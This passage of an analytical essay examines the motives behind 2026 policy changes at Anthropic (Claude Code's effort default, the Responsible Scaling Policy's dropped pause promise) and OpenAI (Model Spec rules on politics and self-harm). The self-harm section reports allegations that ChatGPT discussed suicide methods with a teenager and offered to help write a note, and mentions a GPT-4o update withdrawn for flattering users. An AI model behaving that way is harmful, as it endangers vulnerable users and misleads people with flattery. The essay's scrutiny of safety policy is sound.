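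It is harder to tell whose cost Cherny meant. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for a limited amount of use. When Claude thinks less, it uses fewer tokens, so subscribers' allowances last longer and Anthropic needs less computing power. Anthropic also sets the allowances and tightens them when demand is high. Subscribers who complain about running out may therefore be complaining about Anthropic's shortage of computing power without knowing it, and the company can truthfully say that it acted on user feedback.

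For his usage in March, benvanik paid $400. The report he posted estimates that it would have cost $42,121 at the prices Amazon's cloud service charges for Anthropic's models.

The change of 26 March has the same ambiguity. Anthropic's summary gives the purpose as reducing latency, while its detailed account gives it as reducing "users' cost" of resuming a session. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Cherny answered such doubts with the example of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour and could lose a significant part of their allowance with one message. Preventing that loss benefits the user, but it also benefits Anthropic, because the message uses so much of the allowance as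 a result of the computing power it takes. The bug itself benefited nobody, since it made the servers process more text.

### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

In the postmortem, Anthropic repeated its old assurance: "We never intentionally degrade our models". A few paragraphs later, it reported that it had lowered the default effort knowing that its own tests showed slightly worse results. Whether these statements are consistent depends on what counts as the model. Anthropic did not degrade the trained model, which was the same in March as in February, and programmers who used it through the API could still choose how much it thought.

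A better defense than this technical one is that every tool needs a default, and the previous default, high effort, was not the maximum either. If any setting below the maximum counts as degradation, Claude Code had been degraded since the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also told users about the change and let them reverse it.

But *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop version, or the related product Cowork, could not change the setting. By Anthropic's own account, most people in Claude Code also left it at medium. The September 2025 wording is harder to satisfy, because it promised not to degrade "model quality" due to demand "or other factors". Most customers would take quality to mean the quality of the answers they get, and Anthropic knowingly lowered that to save time. The new sentence is accurate on a narrow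 reading, but a worried customer would be unlikely to read it that way. It also leaves out demand, which customers were asking about.

### How short of computing power Anthropic was

Anthropic has acknowledged the shortage. On 26 March, the day it introduced the caching bug, its employee Thariq Shihipar announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, to manage "growing demand for Claude". He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. A month later the company told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours" (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, 2026). In the same week it tried removing Claude Code from the $20 Pro plan for about 2% of new customers.

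Other signs point the same way. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April, and the service suffered a series of outages. Anthropic refers to failures "during API overload" in the changelog for 16 April. OpenAI's revenue chief wrote in a memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power, though a competitor's claim is weak evidence.

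Nearly all of this evidence dates from three weeks or more after the effort change, and some of what Anthropic did in the meantime doesn't fit an urgent need to save computing capacity. On 13 March it made conversations of up to a million tokens standard for Max, Team and Enterprise customers, who had previously needed extra usage for them. Four days later it raised the default limit on Opus 4.6's output length. Both changes would tend to increase the load on its servers. Anthropic also restored high effort in April, while the shortage continued, although by then customers were canceling their subscriptions.

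Anthropic restored high effort for individual subscribers two weeks later than for everyone else, which is harder to reconcile with its official account. Latency doesn't explain the delay, because a long wait is equally annoying on every plan. Cost could explain it, because customers who pay by the token pay for the extra thinking, while subscribers on a fixed fee don't. But the evidence for this is inconclusive, since Team customers also have subscriptions and were in the first group. Anthropic might also have delayed the change for individual subscribers' benefit, because high effort might have used up their allowances sooner, particularly on Pro.

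### What would separate the motives

The most useful document would be the internal proposal for the 4 March change. If it estimated the savings in computing power, and the people who approved it discussed them, then cost was at least considered. If it contained only waiting times and complaints about frozen screens, Anthropic's account would be much stronger. Records of the alternatives would also help. One way to improve a program that only looks frozen is to show that it is still working, and on 14 and 15 April Anthropic made Claude Code display hints sooner during long operations and improved its thinking indicator. The records could show whether anyone suggested this in March, when the company was instead about to hide the thinking that users could have watched while they waited.

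The suspicion that Claude thinks less when the servers are busy is easier to test. Anthropic could compare the amount of thinking per request with the load on its servers, for similar tasks at the same effort setting. Outsiders could do a rougher version by running identical tasks at busy and quiet hours, if the company reported how many tokens Claude used for thinking, as Laurenzo had asked. A clear link between heavy load and less thinking would contradict the September 2025 statement. Finding no link would clear Anthropic of that charge but would not show why it lowered the default effort, because a lower default saves computing power at all hours.

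## OpenAI's changes to its written rules on politics and self-harm

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its rules, the Model Spec, so anyone can compare the wording. This makes its changes easier to study than Anthropic's changes to Claude Code, which users had to work out from logs and changelogs. OpenAI rewrote much of the Model Spec in February 2025. Journalists suspected that it had changed the rules on political topics to please the new Trump administration, and a bereaved family later alleged that it had changed the rules on suicide to keep people talking to ChatGPT.

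### Old rules that looked new

The first version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), came out on 8 May 2024 and was about 10 pages long. The revision of 12 February 2025 was 63 pages, according to *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. Most of the revision's sentences were therefore new, but some only spelled out what OpenAI had already wanted its models to do.

The press sometimes reported old rules as new. Analytics Insight described it as a change that ChatGPT should affirm both that Black lives matter and that all lives matter, but both answers were already in the 2024 version. That version also included the rule that the model should present views "from any point of an opinion spectrum", which OpenAI illustrated with a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader. Refusing this request is wrong in both versions. The recommended answer from 2024 opens with a sentence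 about Stalin's millions of victims, while the 2025 answer mentions them in a subordinate clause and gets to the argument sooner.

A comparison can also suggest a reversal that didn't happen if it ignores what the user said. In 2024 OpenAI approved of "I'm not here to persuade you!" as a reply to a user who insisted that the Earth is flat. In 2025 it listed almost the same words, "I'm not here to convince you!", as a violation when the user had asked the model to change their mind about taxes.

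OpenAI (2025) loosened its written rules on politics by adding a guideline headed "No topic is off limits", which states that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "is itself a form of agenda". Guidelines have the lowest of the document's four levels of authority, so the context of a conversation can override them. OpenAI also tightened its rules by adding a ban on content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. The ban has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it.

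The written rules do not show how ChatGPT behaved. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used" the Model Spec in that form. In February 2025 it wrote that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, and that the public version might not include every detail. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) repeats both warnings.

### Courting the new administration

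In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it had revised the rules in response to outside feedback, its own research and its experience of serving users. It said the new version "reinforces" its commitment to intellectual freedom, meaning that people should be able to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". It had also asked about 1,000 people to review its models' behavior and some proposed rules. It said their views had led to some of the changes but did not say which.

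The revision came 23 days after Donald Trump took office. *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints* recalled that David Sacks, the administration's AI "czar", had singled out ChatGPT as "programmed to be woke". *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI might be trying to win the administration's favor. heise online's *Model Specs* made a similar connection and noted that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also promised to allow more freedom of expression. OpenAI denied having political motives and said its embrace of intellectual freedom reflected a long-held belief.

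OpenAI's record supports the denial to some extent. Six months before the election, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that its models should "inform, not influence", and said it especially wanted public comments on that principle. It also promised to share changes to the document over the following year, so an update was due by the spring of 2025 whoever won. According to Analytics Insight, Altman had earlier called ChatGPT's political bias a "shortcoming", after complaints that the chatbot would write a flattering poem about Joe Biden but not about Trump.

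But this aim was old, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI began to emphasize it. The original announcement of May 2024 doesn't contain the words "intellectual freedom", but by February 2025 OpenAI was using them in a section heading. In one of the new examples, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and the right answer is just "Yes". Few users need help with that question, so OpenAI was probably thinking of people who believed that chatbots had become too politically correct.

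A political motive would not conflict with the Model Spec. One of the three goals OpenAI lists at the start of the revision is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. Staying on good terms with the government plausibly serves that goal.

My best guess is that OpenAI would have adopted most of these rules under any president, but chose the slogan "No topic is off limits" with Trump in mind. Dated drafts would help to test this. If the slogan was already in a draft from the summer of 2024, when nobody knew who would win the election, Trump's victory can't have been necessary for it. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's later account of the document, still says that the company values "intellectual freedom". This will be stronger evidence that OpenAI means it if the company keeps saying so under a government that dislikes the idea.

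### What the bias measurements add

In October 2025, eight months after the revision, OpenAI published a test of its models' neutrality in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from a heated liberal one through a neutral one to a heated conservative one. On immigration, for instance, one question includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and another begins "Our country is being invaded".

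GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models being tested, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without a valid reason.

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Heated liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than heated conservative ones did. From a sample of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

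OpenAI published no scores for its models from before the February revision, so the scores can't show what the revision achieved. GPT-4o was older than the revision, but OpenAI had updated it since. The model with the worst score, o3, came out two months after the revision. Unjustified refusals, which OpenAI had wanted to reduce, were rare in the models it tested, but without an earlier figure readers can't tell whether they had ever been common.

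The grader may also have missed some refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to check Claude's grading on 250 prompts from a similar test. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one was a polite refusal that sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

The test slightly supports OpenAI's account of its motives. OpenAI spent months on a measurement and reported a result that partly supported its conservative critics, when a company that wanted only to please the White House could have stopped at the slogan. But a published score is also useful to show those critics. *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on 'bias' in ChatGPT* places the test at the end of a "yearslong effort" to deal with conservative complaints, which suggests that the pressure and OpenAI's response both began before Trump's return.

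According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. OpenAI could satisfy both these users and the administration with the same change, so its behavior doesn't show which of them it was responding to.

### Where the rule on self-harm went

OpenAI did not mention suicide or self-harm when it announced the February revision, so it gave no specific reason for changing its rules on them. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16, allege that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged. Their August 2025 lawsuit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers filed in October, alleges that OpenAI weakened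 its protections for people in crisis twice before Raine's death, both times for that reason.

The plaintiffs allege that from July 2022 to May 2024 OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. The guidelines they quote are narrower and deal with users who request "inappropriate content", which includes content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. This clearly covers a request for a story glorifying suicide, but it is less clear that it covers a user who says they feel suicidal.

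In the first Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI made this advice a default and included a reminder of the rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Users and developers could not override rules, so OpenAI had ranked the self-harm rule above the advice in writing. The plaintiffs allege that the advice made engagement the "primary directive", ahead of that rule.

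According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI weakened the protections again in February 2025 when it took self-harm out of its "disallowed content" and put it under "Take extra care in risky situations". OpenAI did move the rule, but it kept the prohibition word for word, under its own heading and at the highest level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the outside reader thezvi, includes the prohibition in its list of the new rules. Edelson PC also acknowledges in the complaint that the prohibition remained, while alleging that OpenAI knew it was ineffective. A press summary of the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), omits this acknowledgement and wrongly claims that OpenAI "downgraded" the prohibition to an instruction to take care.

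A smaller edit helps the plaintiffs more. OpenAI's 2024 rule was that the model "should not" change or quit the conversation, and in 2025 OpenAI changed this to "should never". Both versions listed "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as a wrong reply to a suicidal user. The plaintiffs are therefore right that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to end such conversations. However, the instruction to stay in the conversation had less authority than the prohibition, and in the same passage OpenAI told the model to encourage people to seek help elsewhere.

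### The alleged motive

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI came to see refusals as a disruption that shortened the time people spent on ChatGPT. Jay Edelson, one of their lawyers, told TIME (2025) that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence concerns timing. OpenAI published the first Model Spec five days before it launched GPT-4o. After the February revision, they say, Raine's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and the share of his messages with self-harm language rose about tenfold. But OpenAI also updated GPT-4o itself in late March, about a month before an update it withdrew because the model flattered users. A teenager whose condition was getting worse might also have used a chatbot more often whatever the rules were.

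The wording also has an innocent explanation. Someone who confides that they are suicidal and gets the reply "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and stop looking for help. The instructions to offer crisis lines fit this explanation, since a company that cared only about longer conversations would have little reason to include them. But OpenAI could have had both motives and written the same text.

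The rules may also have had little effect on what ChatGPT told Raine. The plaintiffs allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help him write a note. If so, it broke the written rule against enabling self-harm.

Edelson PC's own complaint contains evidence for a different cause. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-question tests but only 73.5% in OpenAI's tests of longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. This weakness could have led to the same answers whatever rules the Model Spec contained. It would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, since the plaintiffs also allege that the company knew about it.

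In the response it filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. These points concern the cause of his death, not why OpenAI rewrote its rules. When the amended complaint came out, the company declined to discuss the specifics and said that it continuously refined its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

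### What a lawsuit can uncover

OpenAI had itself published the rules that the press summary presented as "bombshell evidence". The plaintiffs could not yet support their most important claim about what the company knew, which is that its internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. They allege this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but do not know at first hand.

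A lawsuit can uncover evidence for such a belief. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial and question its employees under oath, which journalists and researchers cannot do. The Raines could ask for drafts of the February revision, staff comments on them, and any forecast of how the new wording would affect use. They also have a strong reason to look for a motive. According to TIME, the amended complaint changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

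This often takes years. The lawyers ask only for what is relevant to their claims, and a company can usually withhold the confidential advice of its own lawyers. Judges often allow the parties to file sensitive documents under seal, and many cases settle before trial, so the public may never see the best evidence. When documents come out, the plaintiffs will have picked the emails that look worst for the company. If a jury decided that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death, it would also have no need to decide why OpenAI changed its rules.

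A lawsuit also requires someone who has suffered a harm that the law recognizes. The Raines can sue over the rules on suicide, but it is hard to see who could sue over "No topic is off limits". The drafts that would show whether OpenAI had the new administration in mind may be in the same folder as the drafts on self-harm, but a judge would probably consider them irrelevant to the Raines' case.

The Raines asked for a jury trial. It is unclear how far their case had progressed by December 2026, or whether it had made any of OpenAI's internal documents public. By then many others were suing the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a week in October in which eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that week in the San Francisco court where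 the Raines had filed theirs. Each case that gets far enough will let another group of lawyers ask for OpenAI's records, so OpenAI would have to settle or win many of them early to keep those records private.

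## Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause

The Model Spec covers how OpenAI's models should behave, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy limits which models the company may build and release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, to stop training or hold back a model if its safeguards had fallen behind. Claude's manner did not change, but the case is an unusually good example of how a company's reasons develop. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since 2023, usually with reasons for the changes, and the man who led the 2026 rewrite published his own account the day it came out. Anthropic also openly named competition as a reason, the self-interested motive a skeptic would suspect.

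### The promise of 2023

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, on if-then rules. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to produce a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones, and Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's central commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

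Anthropic (2026) writes that it had hoped staff would build safeguards faster if a launch depended on them. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, that governments might turn it into law, and that when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade others to act. It expected that some of the later safeguards would be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

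This list was written in 2026, so hindsight may have made it neater. But Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, remembers similar aims. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal and quotes METR's original post, which advised companies to leave themselves a way out in case careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. So the argument Anthropic used to drop its promise in 2026 was already circulating when it made the promise.

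### How the promise loosened

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones passed a danger threshold or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

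In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. By then, Karnofsky had been pushing for about three months to abandon the approach.

Anthropic had also begun to relax rules that it found hard to meet. In October 2024 it admitted finishing some safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months because rushing makes tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

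According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company made the second change because it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and the few employees capable of stealing one added little to that risk. Karnofsky gives another reason. Some colleagues had thought that ASL-3 was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorized access, which he calls "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Both reasons may be true, but someone who read only the changelog would think the protection was unnecessary without learning that it was also out of reach.

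### What version 3.0 changed

In the version of 24 February 2026, Anthropic made two separate lists, one of what it would do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thought the whole industry should do. The first consists mainly of keeping the ASL-3 safeguards it already had and pursuing research and security goals. The second includes security strong enough to resist theft by state-backed hackers, which Anthropic had previously required for its own future models. Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund point out that it did not lower any safeguard already in use. They also note that it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

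Anthropic introduced several things in exchange:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself. It describes them as "not hard commitments".
- Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks.
- Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version omits important information.
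- Anthropic will still delay development in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good.

Under the last item, Anthropic still promises to delay, but the promise is much weaker. Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the upsides and downsides of these conditions are both "pretty low".

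### Three accounts of the same decision

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The announcement gives two further reasons: Washington had turned against regulation, and Anthropic's tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. A company that cannot show that its model is dangerous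 has little chance of persuading its rivals to stop.

In remarks to TIME reported by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models. He said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Karnofsky gives a different explanation. He wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. In his view, the worst flaw was the pressure the promise put on Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could be "extremely damaging", so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant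 abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made any unreasonable judgments.

This reason is missing from the official announcement, probably because it reflects badly on decisions Anthropic had already made. Two weeks earlier, the company had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misalignment, but not necessarily a pause. Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

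The two accounts also disagree about competition. In Anthropic's official account, competition is a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but nobody wants to go first. Karnofsky writes, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem." He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If the official account is right, companies could help by each promising to stop if the others did, but if Karnofsky is right, only governments could make the others stop.

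Competition alone also cannot explain why Anthropic had to drop the old policy, because the company could already lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky says he did not want to wait and use that exception because the company would have had two incompatible plans in the meantime, and because invoking it at the last moment would have shown other developers that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed.

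Karnofsky's account is the more convincing of the two because it is more specific, includes something embarrassing, and explains why the existing exception was not enough. Drake Thomas, another employee, said that staff had been able to read early discussion of such a rewrite since January 2025, so events in early 2026 cannot have prompted the idea. But Karnofsky did not make the decision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them. Mowshowitz was told that the board approved this one only "very recently". The board's members have not published their reasons. They might have rejected a repair of design flaws if there had been no commercial pressure, or approved it only because of that pressure.

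Anthropic's leaders had a commercial motive to drop the promise soon, because keeping it had cost the company relatively little until then but was about to become very expensive. According to Karnofsky, they saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, potentially for years, or doing something almost as drastic.

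### Whether an admitted motive is more believable

In the disputes over OpenAI's political rules and Claude Code's default effort, critics suspected a motive that the company had denied or played down. Here Anthropic volunteered its motive. People tend to believe admissions that hurt the speaker, and this one hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises.

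However, Anthropic acknowledged competitive pressure in the most respectable terms. It said that if it fell behind, it would lose the ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". It did not mention customers, investors or the value of its employees' shares. Kaplan came a little closer to a commercial reason when he said that a company that stopped would "most likely lose relevance as an innovator".

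Anthropic's admission that competition affected the decision is good evidence that it did. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic cared about competition for the sake of safety, because a company that falls behind loses money as well as influence. The admission also makes the decision harder to attack. Uncovering a hidden motive would show that the company misled people, but a critic who points to competition is only repeating the announcement. The remaining dispute is over whether a pause by Anthropic would make the world safer, which no internal document could settle.

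If Anthropic were far ahead, a delay would cost it sales but wouldn't let careless rivals set the pace. A company worried about safety would therefore wait, while one worried about revenue would release its model. Anthropic has promised to wait in this situation. The promise would be a good test of its stated reason if outsiders could tell when the company was far enough ahead, but Anthropic decides that itself.

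### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came to pause, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They preferred dropping the promise because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they valued the new reports on internal models.

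They still had several objections. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than one that carries on after publishing a report that the risk is high. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They also argued that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

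Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he thinks Anthropic broke its word, and that it had benefited from being believed. Years earlier, when someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, answered that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy firmly bound Anthropic to its promise. Such assurances could help Anthropic recruit people worried about AI and answer critics who wanted stricter laws.

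Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the lines were, not promising they would never move. Thomas also considers the remark a poor example. But he concedes that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, himself included, presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this deserves criticism.

This shifts some of the doubt from Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise in 2026 to its reasons for making it in 2023. Its main argument for dropping the promise was that pausing alone does little good, a risk METR had already discussed in 2023. Anthropic's leaders either accepted that argument at the time and let people rely on a promise they expected to abandon, or came to accept it later, though they could have considered it in 2023. The evidence suggests that different people believed different things. Some employees apparently took the promise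 at face value, while Karnofsky, who began advising Anthropic about a year after it made the promise, had always seen such policies as a first draft.

### From version 3.1 to the delay of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes.

| Version | Main changes | Reason given |
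|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | A new definition of the threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover | Clarification |
| 3.2 (29 April) | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3 (26 May) | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To fit the threat "of concern" more closely |
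| 3.4 (8 July) | Another new definition of the AI research threshold; full Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of nearly all | Problems that came up in discussion; secrecy in a growing company |

The research threshold matters most, because crossing it can trigger the compulsory outside review. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross it just by keeping progress steady. Suppose AI tools kept AI research at its former pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason is coherent, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. Still, the clarification makes the threshold harder to cross, and Karnofsky had warned of the pressure on Anthropic to find that its models were below such thresholds. That pressure should be weaker now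 that crossing one no longer forces a pause, and the Trust can request a review whether or not a model crosses the threshold.

Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months before the target date.

In the change to version 3.1 that looked least important, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the policy did not require it. This soon became relevant. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*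 (Johnson, 2026) says instead that the release was delayed by six weeks. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse.

In February, Kaplan said that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training, yet nine months later the company postponed training on its own for six weeks. The two positions are compatible, because a six-week delay gives competitors much less of an opening than an indefinite pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it gave up the obligation to pause but kept the option.

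The pause is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a serious loss. Nolan reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Six weeks and a higher share price hardly meet that standard, although nobody could have been sure beforehand how investors would react.

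Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of the collective action argument, because a company that believed the argument would want rules that bound everyone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from a way to slow or temporarily pause AI development. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development. Williams and Freund had said that Anthropic's own logic required such a law. The proposal came after an election in which, as Johnson notes, many voters had turned against AI, so supporting regulation had also become easier. A company near the front of the race might also welcome a rule that slowed everyone down.

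### A legal duty to give reasons

California now requires AI companies to explain some changes of this kind. Under its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification".

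SB 53 does not specify what a justification must contain. A justification is an argument for a change, and a company can write a good one without revealing what led to the decision. A company could therefore satisfy this provision, taken alone, by publishing a pretext on time.

Another provision of SB 53 comes closer to testing whether a developer's stated reasons are true. It bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but a pretext might break the law. To win such a case, California would have to show that the company's account of its motives counted as a statement about managing risk, that it was materially false or misleading, and that the exemption did not apply. The company could answer that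 it had described the risk and its safeguards correctly, whatever it had said about its reasons.

Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 18 minutes of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue had reached $30 billion a year by April 2026. The most useful part of the law for exposing a pretext may be its protection for employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report violations, because they are likely to know why a framework changed.

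The duty to publish a justification may not have applied to version 3.0 at all. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it meets SB 53's requirements through "separate compliance frameworks". If the separate document is its framework for legal purposes, Anthropic could have rewritten the Responsible Scaling Policy without giving the state any justification, and its explanation in February went beyond what this part of the law required. The ban on misleading statements is broader and could cover the February announcement as well. (Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, securities law also limits what it can tell investors.)

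The developer is also the first to decide whether a change is material. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", but acknowledged in the same changelog entry that its new definition of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". In a framework covered by SB 53, whether a company calls a change clarificatory or substantive could determine whether it has to justify the change publicly.

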